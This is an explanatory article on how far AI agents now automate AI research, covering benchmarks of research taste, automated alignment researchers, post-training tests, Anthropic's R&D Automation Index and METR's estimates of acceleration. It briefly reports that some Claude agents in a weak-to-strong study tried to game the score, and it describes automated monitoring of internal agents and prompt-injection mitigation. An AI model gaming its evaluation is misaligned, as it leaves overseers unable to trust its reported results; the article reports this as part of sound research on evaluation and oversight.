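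Models also do better when they think more between experiments. At low, medium and maximum reasoning effort, Opus 5.0 had multipliers of 0.58×, 0.97× and 1.29×. Jaffe and Sherburn also tried a version in which Opus 5.0 had to write 200,000 tokens before it could sit idle during an experiment. It used the time to search the literature more widely, make numerical predictions of results and decide in advance when to stop a failing experiment. This version cost 53% more than ordinary Opus 5.0 and was about 1.4 times as efficient, though the efficiency gain could be due to chance.

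### Why the multiplier sped up and the scores did not

From 2023 until December 2025, the compute multiplier of the best models doubled about every 14 months. Since the release of GPT-5.2 that December, it has doubled every 3.0 months (95% interval: 1.7 to 5.0 months). Final scores have doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no clear sign of acceleration.

Both can be true because improvements get harder to find during a run. Suppose the expert's score is 0.90 after 10 hours, 0.95 after 20 and 1.00 when the run ends after 40. A model that is always 0.05 ahead reaches 1.00 after 20 hours, so its multiplier is 2× and its final score is 1.05. A model that is always 0.10 ahead reaches 1.00 after 10 hours, so its multiplier is 4× and its final score is 1.10. The second model's multiplier is twice as large, but its final score is less than 5% higher.

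The real results follow this pattern. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.5, the final score rose by 13% while the multiplier rose 2.7-fold. Among weaker models, the score differed more than the multiplier. GPT-5's final score is 2.4 times that of o1, but its multiplier is only 1.7 times as large. An expert passes such low scores in the first few hours, when progress is fast, so even a large difference in score corresponds to little computing time.

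Some of the acceleration may therefore come from models reaching the range where an expert needs a lot of computing for each further gain, rather than from models improving faster than before. Jaffe and Sherburn recalculated the trend in many ways, such as by leaving out the two newest models, and the doubling time stayed close to three months. But it lengthened when they cut the budget to well below 40 hours, as expected if the shape of the curves matters.

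The multiplier shows how much sooner a laboratory would get the same result, and forecasters can use it to model how quickly AI might speed up its own development. The final score shows how much better the result would be if the laboratory used its whole budget, and by that measure Opus 5.5 is only modestly ahead of the experts.

### No inventions, and too much trust in lucky results

Did the models win with new ideas? Jaffe and Sherburn had Fable 5.0 search the literature and sort 540 of the models' final submissions into four classes:

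- **Tuned:** a known recipe with adjusted settings.
- **Composed:** a new combination of known methods.
- **Modified:** a combination in which at least one method has a changed structure.
- **Invented:** a submission with at least one component that does not exist in the literature.

None of the 540 experiments was an invention, and neither was any of about 1,600 others from the most successful runs, including failed ones. The experts invented nothing either. Of their submissions, 20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. The models' lack of inventions therefore does not put them behind the experts on these tasks. With 40 hours on one chip, combining known methods well is probably a better strategy than trying to invent a new one.

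The models were worse than the experts at telling real improvements from the random variation between training runs. In the strongest human runs, the experts began by measuring this variation and later ignored any single improvement smaller than it. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment from a new random starting point.

The experts also worked in smaller steps. In their best runs they proposed about 49 experiments on average, twice as many as Opus 5.5, and usually changed one thing at a time. Fable 5.1 put several training runs into one experiment and seldom stopped one because the idea looked bad. These differences make Opus 5.5's lead more surprising and suggest that better habits could increase it.

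Newer models are better at using the whole budget. After 30 hours of computing, 43% of Fable 5.1's runs were still improving, compared with 21% of GPT-5's. Older models such as o1 often found one solution that worked and then spent most of their time adjusting its settings.

Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether models could predict the results of experiments, since a researcher who can do so doesn't need to run them. They used 1,173 experiments from the main runs and gave each model the scores of earlier experiments in the same run. A simple guess is that the next score will equal the last one. Even the best possible predictions would be slightly wrong, because training is partly random. Models have closed about half the gap between the simple guess's error and that minimum error. If progress continues at the same rate, they will have closed 90% of it by about October 2030. This skill has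 improved much more slowly than the compute multiplier.

### When nobody supplies the score

Progress on TasteVal's tasks is easier to measure than progress in most AI research. Scoring an attempt usually takes less than ten minutes, and the visible score predicts the hidden one well. In a laboratory, researchers often have to work out how to tell whether a model has improved.

To see how much this matters, Jaffe and Sherburn changed four of the tasks so that the Researcher no longer knew exactly how its work would be scored and got no scores while working. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12× to 0.54×, and Opus 4.5's from 0.14× to about 0.06×. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts had been able to see their scores, and their performance might have fallen as much without them, so the lower multipliers are not evidence that Opus 5.0 is worse than people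 at vague tasks.

The models sensibly built their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often used public datasets that matched its guess about the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly tested on a set-aside part of its training data, which was often a poor guide to the final score.

Jaffe and Sherburn wrote all the tasks themselves, so TasteVal does not test whether a model can pick a problem worth solving. It also does not test whether a model can plan experiments that need thousands of chips, where a bad choice wastes far more compute than an hour or two on one H100.

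### Anthropic's next-step test

Anthropic has tested models' judgment on less tidy problems from its own researchers' work. It picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, drawn from sessions between January and March 2026 in which researchers used Claude to investigate open-ended questions, such as why a training run kept crashing. A model saw only the work up to that point and suggested a next step. Another copy of Claude, which saw how the session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better.

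Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the human choice in 51% of these moments, and Mythos Preview did so in 64% in April 2026. But Anthropic had picked the moments because the human choice was poor, so even a mediocre suggestion had a good chance of winning. When the company ran the test on 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

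A rough calculation shows how much the choice of moments matters. Suppose a share b of all research decisions are detours like those in the first set, the rest are like those in the second, and Mythos Preview wins 64% of the first kind and 20% of the second. It would win more than half of all decisions only if

0.64b + 0.20(1 − b) > 0.5,

which means that b would have to be above 68%. Researchers who went wrong at two decisions out of three would not get far, so the test gives no reason to think that Mythos Preview chooses better than Anthropic's researchers overall. Anthropic does not claim this. It treats the 64% as a way to compare models over time, and says that people are still better at research taste for now.

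The suggestions could still be useful as second opinions if the researcher can tell the good ones from the bad. The judge had the advantage of information about how the session ended, but this showed only where the researcher's choice had led, because nobody tried the model's suggestion. In TasteVal, by contrast, the Coder ran the experiments.

### Which project is worth doing?

A choice between whole projects is harder to test, because each one could take months to carry out. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) uses the opinions of experienced researchers instead. The benchmark has 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, and a model has to predict which proposal in each pair a researcher preferred.

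Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals in response to questions based mostly on real ones from human researchers. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience then scored the proposals from 1 to 5. At first their preferences agreed only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Baig and colleagues had the researchers discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores. Sometimes one of them had misread a proposal. More often they disagreed about whether a technique would work, or about how to weigh a project's importance against its difficulty and novelty.

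For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs for which a researcher was strongly confident and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers would agree with these preferences 77% of the time. Fable 5 agreed with them 60% of the time, and the other models tested did no better than chance. Random guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between about 40% and 60%, so Fable 5's result is only slightly better than guessing.

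Some of the models' mistakes had little to do with research. Swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, where this bias matters less.

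Opus 5.0 scored close to chance on TASTE but did at least as well as the experts on TasteVal. These results are compatible because predicting which project other people would choose, as TASTE requires, is a different skill from finding a good next experiment on a fixed problem. No one carried out the TASTE proposals, so a model that disagreed with the researchers might sometimes have had the better judgment. The researchers' low initial agreement also suggests that for many pairs there is no settled expert opinion to predict.

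*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested whether models can choose between their own ideas. Six models read seven recent papers on language processing, proposed small follow-up experiments, usually five at a time, and ranked them. Other agents then tried to run all 415 experiments, and three models judged the results. They rated 194 as sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way.

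The experiment a model ranked first was the most valuable of its five 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. Taking the experiment the model had written down first worked about as well. Models tended to write down the obvious experiments first and then rank them in roughly the same order. Kanke did not have human researchers do the same task, so it is unknown whether people are better at picking the best of their own ideas.

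## Better training methods and data: two tests of whether gains carry over

Laboratories usually try out new training methods and data on small models, because large training runs cost too much to repeat. This is useful only if the gains carry over to the models they release. TasteVal did not test whether they do, and many nanoGPT speedrun records probably help only at the contest's small scale. Two experiments from 2026 tested this more directly, one with training methods that agents invented and the other with training data that agents chose.

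### A weak teacher and a strong student

The first experiment belongs to alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend. If AI systems become more capable than people, people will have to train them with judgments that are sometimes wrong. Researchers imitate this situation with two language models. A weak model stands in for the human teacher and labels the training examples, and a stronger model, the student, learns from the labels. The student may copy the teacher's mistakes, but it can also surpass the teacher, because it learned a lot in pre-training and may need the labels only to learn how to use that knowledge.

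In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to a team of Claude agents. The teacher was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the student was a newer Qwen model with four billion. In the main task, a model reads two chatbot replies and must pick the better one.

The measure of success was the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (method − weak) / (ceiling − weak).

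Here "weak" is the teacher's score, "ceiling" is the student's score after training on correct labels, and "method" is the student's score after training with the teacher's help. If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 80%, and a method brings the student to 65%, the PGR is 5/20, or 0.25. A PGR of 1 means that the weak teacher was as useful as correct labels would have been, though the student may still make mistakes.

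### Seven days of human work and 800 hours of agent work

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, then worked for five days and reached 0.97. They proposed their own ideas, ran the experiments and shared findings and code. Their combined 800 hours of work cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

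If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, they spent 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. They used only known methods, while the agents could invent new ones and had the researchers' code to start from. The agents could also submit predictions for scoring without limit, so part of the 0.97 may come from fitting the test data. Some agents tried to game the score, and the researchers disqualified the attempts they detected.

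The human researchers also seem to have missed easy gains. One of the agents' simpler methods trains the student first on the half of the examples the teacher is most confident about, then on all of them at half the learning rate. Its PGR was 0.68, although the researchers had already tried training only on confident labels.

People chose the problem and the measure, and gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as looking inside the model or reweighting the data. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents without separate starting points quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still almost tripled the human score.

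### How the best methods work

Several of the methods rely heavily on what the student has already learned. One, with a PGR of 0.93, uses the numbers the student computes internally as it processes two replies. Without labels, the method looks for a pattern in these numbers that gives opposite answers when the replies swap places. It then gives more weight in training to examples on which this pattern agrees with the teacher.

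After a round of ordinary training, the method makes small random changes to the student's parameters and favours those that make its answers confident and consistent. Let p be the probability the student gives that the first reply is better, and q the same probability after the replies swap places. The score for one example is

(1 − |p − (1 − q)|) × |2p − 1|.

If p is 0.9 and the student sticks to its choice, q is 0.1 and the score is 0.8. If the student always prefers whichever reply comes first, p and q might both be 0.9, and the score would be only 0.16. Calculating the score doesn't require correct labels, so the student can raise its score without a better teacher.

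Another method, with a PGR of 0.78, corrects the teacher's labels. It first asks the untrained student to compare the replies, using several wordings and both orders, and estimates how reliable the teacher is on different kinds of example. It then combines the two opinions with Bayes' rule. For instance, the student may give reply A a 70% chance of being better when the teacher has chosen B. If the teacher is right about 80% of such examples, the chance that A is better is

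(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) ≈ 0.37,

and the corrected label still favours B. If the teacher is right only 55% of the time, the chance rises to 0.66 and the label favours A. The student trains on the corrected labels, and its improved judgments then help to correct them again.

Wen and colleagues could understand all the methods, and say that checking them took far less time than inventing them would have.

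### New tasks and a larger model

The researchers tested whether two of the best ideas also worked on mathematics and code, where the student has to judge whether a solution is correct. They could adjust each method's settings but not the method itself. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about twice the human result on code. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but reduced performance on code. It depends on the student's untrained judgments, which are much poorer for code than for mathematics.

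The researchers also tried one idea on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The gain was about 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Anthropic calls the idea the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the label-correcting method, which had a PGR of 0.78.

That method needs the untrained model to have clear preferences, and on Anthropic's data those preferences were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers had measured them only by making the model choose between A and B in a single token, and suspect that letting it reason first might have worked better. One trial of one method is little evidence about the others. But it shows that a gain can disappear even if the original result was right, because the method used a signal that was strong in one model and dataset and weak in another.

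### Improving several tests at once

A follow-up study suggests that the choice of tests affects whether gains carry over. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had teams of Claude Opus 4.8 agents reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, such as deception and agreeing with a user's false beliefs. For each behaviour, the agents had to improve results on three to five tests at once. Their score was the geometric mean of the improvements, so a method scored zero if it left the result on any one test unchanged.

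For all ten behaviours, the top method also improved scores on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. The gains carried over far less when a team had only one test to improve on. Its best method against prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the text it is processing, closed 70.9% of the gap to a perfect score on that test. On two other prompt-injection tests, the method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened it by 11.9% on the other.

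Even the broader methods made the models worse at following detailed instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. A check for lost abilities was supposed to reject harmful methods, but it could not reliably detect drops of less than about 11 to 13 points.

The study also compared the agents with 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven behaviours that the researchers worked on. However, the researchers could not see results and revise their ideas, and each winning agent method was the best of roughly 150, so Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct contest.

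In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. The trained model scored 65% on a behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This was a better result at production scale than the Sonnet 4 trial, but Sonnet 5 worked directly on the large model, so the trial did not test whether gains carry over from a small one. Sonnet 5 had also been working to raise the score on that same audit.

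### Post-training for a single test

Agents that choose their own training data can also do well on one test without producing a generally useful model. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ten hours on one H100 to post-train a small model for a single test, in an area such as mathematics, coding or health advice, using data and methods they chose themselves. The benchmark covers four models and seven tests, and compares the agents' results with those of the models' official post-trained versions, which serve as the human baseline.

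In March 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%. The untrained models averaged 7.5%, or 18.1% with a few worked examples in the prompt, and the official versions averaged 51.1%. The agents lost time to practical mistakes. In one run, Opus 4.5 started a training job that needed almost 15 hours, used up more than half of its ten-hour budget, and had to start again with less data.

Human know-how helped a little. In *AutoTrainess*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 written procedures, based on human engineers' experience, for planning, preparing data, training and testing. Its average score rose from 23.2% to 26.9%, still about half the official result. Neither paper tested Opus 5 or later Claude models, so these scores are probably out of date as a measure of what agents can do.

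On some narrow tasks, models trained by AI agents beat the official versions. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to call software functions correctly 89% of the time, compared with 67% for Google's own version.

Official post-training usually takes thousands of GPU hours, and the agent had ten. But Google was building a general-purpose model, while the agent only had to do well on one test. PostTrainBench does not measure what the agent's version lost in other subjects.

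### Choosing training data for five subjects

*ParetoRSI-Gym* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) made this trade-off part of the task by requiring agents to improve a small model in mathematics, science, medicine, finance and code at once. The name refers to a Pareto improvement, a change that makes something better without making anything else worse.

In each of a run's five rounds, the agent searches Hugging Face, a public library of models and datasets, and selects up to 40,000 training examples. A fixed program trains the model on them and tests it in all five subjects. The agent sees the scores and the model's wrong answers, revises its written notes on what works, and decides whether to start the next round from the newest model or an earlier one. These tests are only a proxy for the final one, which the researchers run after the last round using questions the agent has never seen.

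The researchers tested three agents, each on three models with three to seven billion parameters. From each run, they took the model with the best proxy score and measured its average change on the hidden questions. Scores rose 2.3 points with Claude Opus 5 and 0.6 with GPT-5.6 Sol, and fell 0.3 with an agent running on a DeepSeek model. In seven of the nine combinations of agent and model, the best round came before the last, so more work often made the model worse.

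The amount of training text was limited, so Opus 5 chose short mathematical solutions for a model called Olmo in order to fit more of them. Olmo had been solving problems with long chains of reasoning, and its mathematics score fell by 20.1 points after it was trained on the short solutions. Opus 5 switched to long solutions in the next round, and the score recovered. In 49 of 50 logged rounds, agents did not open a single full example of the data they had selected.

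For four of the five subjects, the hidden questions came from the same collections as the visible ones. A gain on the hidden questions shows that the agent did more than fit the visible ones, but not that the model would do better on a different kind of test. The largest gain, from 23.7% to 38.5% in medicine, came partly from training the model to end its answer with the letter of an option, which it had often failed to do.

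### What human supervision added

In the human comparison, an agent still found and downloaded the data, but a person decided which examples to use. The comparison is therefore between an agent working alone and an agent working with a person. These are the hidden-test scores for Qwen3-4B-Base, in per cent:

| Version | Mathematics | Science | Medicine | Finance | Code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
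| Before training | 65.3 | 31.9 | 39.4 | 24.5 | 65.0 | 45.2 |
| Opus 5 alone | 61.0 | 33.3 | 43.7 | 24.5 | 71.9 | 46.9 |
| With human supervision | 72.5 | 25.9 | 40.4 | 28.0 | 66.0 | 46.5 |

The agent did better in science, medicine and code, and the human-supervised version did better in mathematics and finance. Wang and colleagues conclude that, on average, human supervision matched or beat the strongest agent for every model. Here the agent was 0.3 points ahead, but repeated training runs typically differ by one to three points in each subject, so this is effectively a tie.

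The human-supervised version was one point ahead on Olmo and seven points ahead on the third model, Ministral. Mathematics accounts for about nine tenths of the Ministral lead, where the human-supervised version scored 65.7% against the agent's 34.6%. Human supervision seems to have helped by avoiding the agents' worst mistake rather than by choosing better data in every subject.

Human supervision did not produce a Pareto improvement on any of the three models. Science scores fell on Qwen and Ministral, and mathematics scores fell on Olmo. Opus 5 achieved a Pareto improvement in the third round of a run on Ministral, but lost it in the next round, when the mathematics score fell below its starting level.

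### Rewriting the training algorithm

*AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents could improve the training algorithm in ten research projects, ranging from reinforcement learning to removing unneeded parameters. An agent had four hours on one B300, a newer Nvidia chip than the H100, and could test its ideas with a quick proxy. The researchers then ran its code from scratch for up to 12 hours and scored the resulting model on a measure the agent could not use, so gains had to carry over from short trials to a longer run.

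A score of 0.1 matches the project's original algorithm, and 1.0 is a perfect result. Above 0.1, the score is

0.1 + 0.9 × (share of the remaining gap closed).

If the original algorithm produces a model that solves 40% of problems and the agent raises this to 50%, the agent closes 10 of the remaining 60 points and scores 0.25. The best system, Claude Opus 5, also averaged 0.25. All 290 attempts together averaged 0.166, and 124 of them, more than two fifths, scored below 0.1, which means they made the original worse or produced no usable model.

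The benchmark has no human expert baseline, so these low scores are not evidence that people would do better. A perfect score may also be impossible, because a language model would have to predict every token with certainty to get one.

About half of the submissions that changed anything adjusted only settings, running time or model size. They scored 0.126 on average, compared with 0.226 for those that changed the learning method or the data. Agents set to reason for longer changed the method or data more often and also scored higher, so these changes may not explain the whole difference.

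Chi and colleagues argue that better algorithms matter most for recursive self-improvement because every later training run can use them. Their benchmark does not test whether gains carry over to later runs, because it runs each new algorithm on the same starting model the agent worked with. A high score therefore does not show whether the algorithm would also help a larger model.

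## How much of Anthropic's own AI research Claude does

All the tests described so far used tasks prepared for an agent. Anthropic has also published figures on how its staff use Claude in their everyday work, which are the fullest public record of AI at work inside a leading laboratory. The figures cover the share of tasks Claude does, how much each person produces, and how fast the company's models improve.

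The share of research tasks Claude does can be very different from how much it increases a team's output or how much sooner the next model arrives. Suppose a team has 100 tasks a week and Claude takes over the 80 easiest, which used to fill half the team's time. Claude now does 80% of the tasks, but by Amdahl's law the team can at most double its output. If the team was mostly waiting for chips, the next model may arrive no sooner.

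### The R&D Automation Index

On 17 September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype of the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which measures Claude's share of the company's AI research. Economists usually study automation by breaking jobs into tasks and asking which tasks machines can do. For American jobs they use a public database called O*NET, and Epoch AI has made a similar list of tasks for AI R&D.

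The index uses Epoch AI's scale of automation levels, from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without people. At AL3, "collaborates", AI can do large chunks of a task under close human direction. At AL4, "leads", it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises, as Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*. To reach AL5, an AI system would have to identify a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and put it into use, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

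IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic built the index. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026. It grouped them under 542 headings, from broad areas of work to 378 specific types of task. Claude then investigated how staff did this work and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels.

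Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. So a person still directed Claude closely for roughly two thirds of the work.

Part of the rise from under 1% to 26% in six months may come from the way the scale works. If Claude improves slightly at many tasks that were just below AL4, they all move up a level at once, and the index jumps. The index also gives little information about which tasks matter most. A laboratory could hand hundreds of routine tasks to AI and still depend on a few people to decide what the next model should be.

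Another problem is that Claude rates its own work. A separate grader helps, but two versions of the same model may share blind spots, and written records probably cover code better than decisions people made in conversation. Anthropic presents the index as something other laboratories could reproduce, with outside validation, according to Campbell (2026) in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Such validation would make the 26% much more convincing.

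Supervision of Claude is also partly automated. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked every action before it was taken, and another system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reached a person. The checks are meant to catch dangerous behaviour rather than bad research, but they show that a person supervising Claude does not watch each step.

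### Code and output per engineer

Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. As a count of lines, 80% may be too low, because the company cannot trace all of Claude's code and other automatic tools wrote some of the rest. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more when scripts and experimental code are included.

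The share of lines written by Claude, however, overstates how much of the research it does. Claude counts as the author of the lines even if an engineer chose the problem, explained the solution and rejected two earlier attempts. A thousand lines for displaying results also count for more than a one-line change that makes training more stable.

The typical Anthropic engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity rather than quality. Many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by spring 2026.

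How much more research does eight times as much code represent? Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that under standard economic assumptions it means researchers more than doubled their output. A common formula from economics shows how such an argument can work. If coding makes up a share a of the work, and people do as much of everything else as before, output grows by a factor of

8^a.

An eightfold increase in lines of code doubles output if coding is a third of the work, and raises it 2.8-fold if coding is half. The weak point is the assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. If Claude needs twice as many lines for the same job, the effective increase in code is fourfold, and output grows about 1.6-fold or 2-fold instead. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

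Some of the extra code also does work nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors in Anthropic's software by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes are useful, but Anthropic would not have assigned an engineer to them for four years, so they did not bring the next model four years closer.

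### What people believe about their own speed

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 of its researchers, and the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude cases like the 800 fixes. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

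A 2025 trial by METR gives reason to distrust such estimates. It involved 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they had contributed to for years. The developers listed real tasks, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. The developers expected AI to cut the time their tasks took by 24%. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers still believed afterwards that it had cut the time by 20%, according to IBM's account of the trial.

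The slowdown is out of date because the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and today's agents can do far more. METR began a larger trial in August 2025, but more and more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, say this probably makes the measured speedup too low. It was also hard to time developers who ran several agents at once. Although the earlier trial no longer shows whether AI helps, it did find that experienced people can be wrong about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

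Survey answers also depend on how the question is worded. In a later survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Speed can increase more than value because AI may help most with the tasks that matter least.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions whether Anthropic's poll captured more than a general impression. It says a poll would be more convincing if the staff clearly understood the different meanings of "productivity" and an outside body asked the questions. METR (2026) had similar doubts about a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, citing the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing.

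According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, by October users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. These estimates came from informal Slack polls. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treats them as very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into them and because individual gains do not add up to the same gain for a company.

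### Why Anthropic did not credit Mythos Preview's jump to AI

Anthropic measures the speed of progress by how fast its models' scores rise on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on the Mythos Preview system card, the internal version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private. Its scores are therefore not comparable with those of the public index.

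The method, item response theory, comes from school and university testing. Each model has a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and the model's expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where a measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If a(C − D) is 2, it should score 88%. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores. When models approach 100% on the easy benchmarks, the harder ones can still tell them apart, so C can keep rising.

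The speed of progress is the slope of the line when C is plotted against each model's release date. In April 2026, Mythos Preview was well above the line through earlier Claude models. Anthropic did not accept one obvious explanation, that Claude had begun to speed up the research.

In the first weeks of internal use, staff made several claims that Mythos Preview had independently produced a major research contribution. Anthropic followed up each claim, and the system card reports that the contributions were real but smaller than they had seemed, or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach a person had specified. In others, the full history of the project made it less clear who deserved the credit. Anthropic acknowledged that it had checked only the positive claims, which could have biased the review.

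The timing also counted against the explanation, because a model's abilities come from research finished before its training ends. Mythos Preview could therefore have contributed little to its own jump. The next model, Opus 4.7, returned to the earlier trend line. A lasting speedup in research should have lifted Opus 4.7 too, whereas a one-off change, such as training a larger model, would produce this pattern.

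### From "not yet by a factor of 2" to about twice as fast

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A factor of two matters because the company's Responsible Scaling Policy sets two conditions for counting AI as having dramatically accelerated its progress, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic's overall progress must be, or be about to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. The cause must also plausibly be AI's work in AI R&D, rather than more computing or other inputs.

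The private version of the report was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also said the true factor could plausibly be above two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. "Not yet by a factor of 2" is a strange way to describe 1.97, particularly when the uncertainty is much larger than the 0.03 difference.

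METR, which had read both versions, said that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's warning threshold.

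METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, gives the newest estimate. METR's staff examined internal data and held about 15 interviews over 11 weeks. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true speedup was 1.3 times or 3 times.

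The main public evidence is again the slope of Anthropic's capability index, which since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as steep as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, the company makes about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. The estimate includes three models that Anthropic had not released. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, gives a figure of about 1.7 without the newest internal models.

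The slope depends on the analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave factors between 1.1 and 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, making the later rise look steeper than it was. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, in which case 1.4 would be the misleading figure.

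METR gives other reasons it could be wrong. The index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, and Anthropic's early progress may have been unusually slow. But the index has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

### How much of the speedup comes from AI

A steeper slope does not show what caused the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. Rodriguez argues in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but cannot explain why it lasted. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably played a large part in late 2025.

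If the pace has gone from 1 to 2, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then the pace without AI would be 1.2. AI therefore makes Anthropic's progress

2 / 1.2 ≈ 1.7

times as fast as it would otherwise be. This is only a rough figure, since both inputs are uncertain, but it is far below the 12-fold gain that staff reported.

The two figures can both be right. Under Amdahl's law, a 12-fold speedup of a share p of the work doubles the overall pace if

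1 / ((1 − p) + p/12) = 2,

which gives p ≈ 0.55. So people could work 12 times as fast on just over half of what determines the pace, and the rest would hold the total down to 2. METR also expects diminishing returns from extra research, and progress depends on computing as well as on people. It had for these reasons thought a large overall acceleration unlikely.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to thezvi. METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation and it has little confidence in that finding.

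Interviews matched the index's picture of Claude as a capable worker under supervision. Researchers told METR that most of the speedup came from AI assisting people. Working alone, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though there were signs that it might soon.

Readers cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the details behind its estimates of algorithmic progress. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check but said the details could help others go faster. He agreed with many of the conclusions and wrote that "AI is speeding up our research, but it’s hard to say exactly how much", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI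 Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

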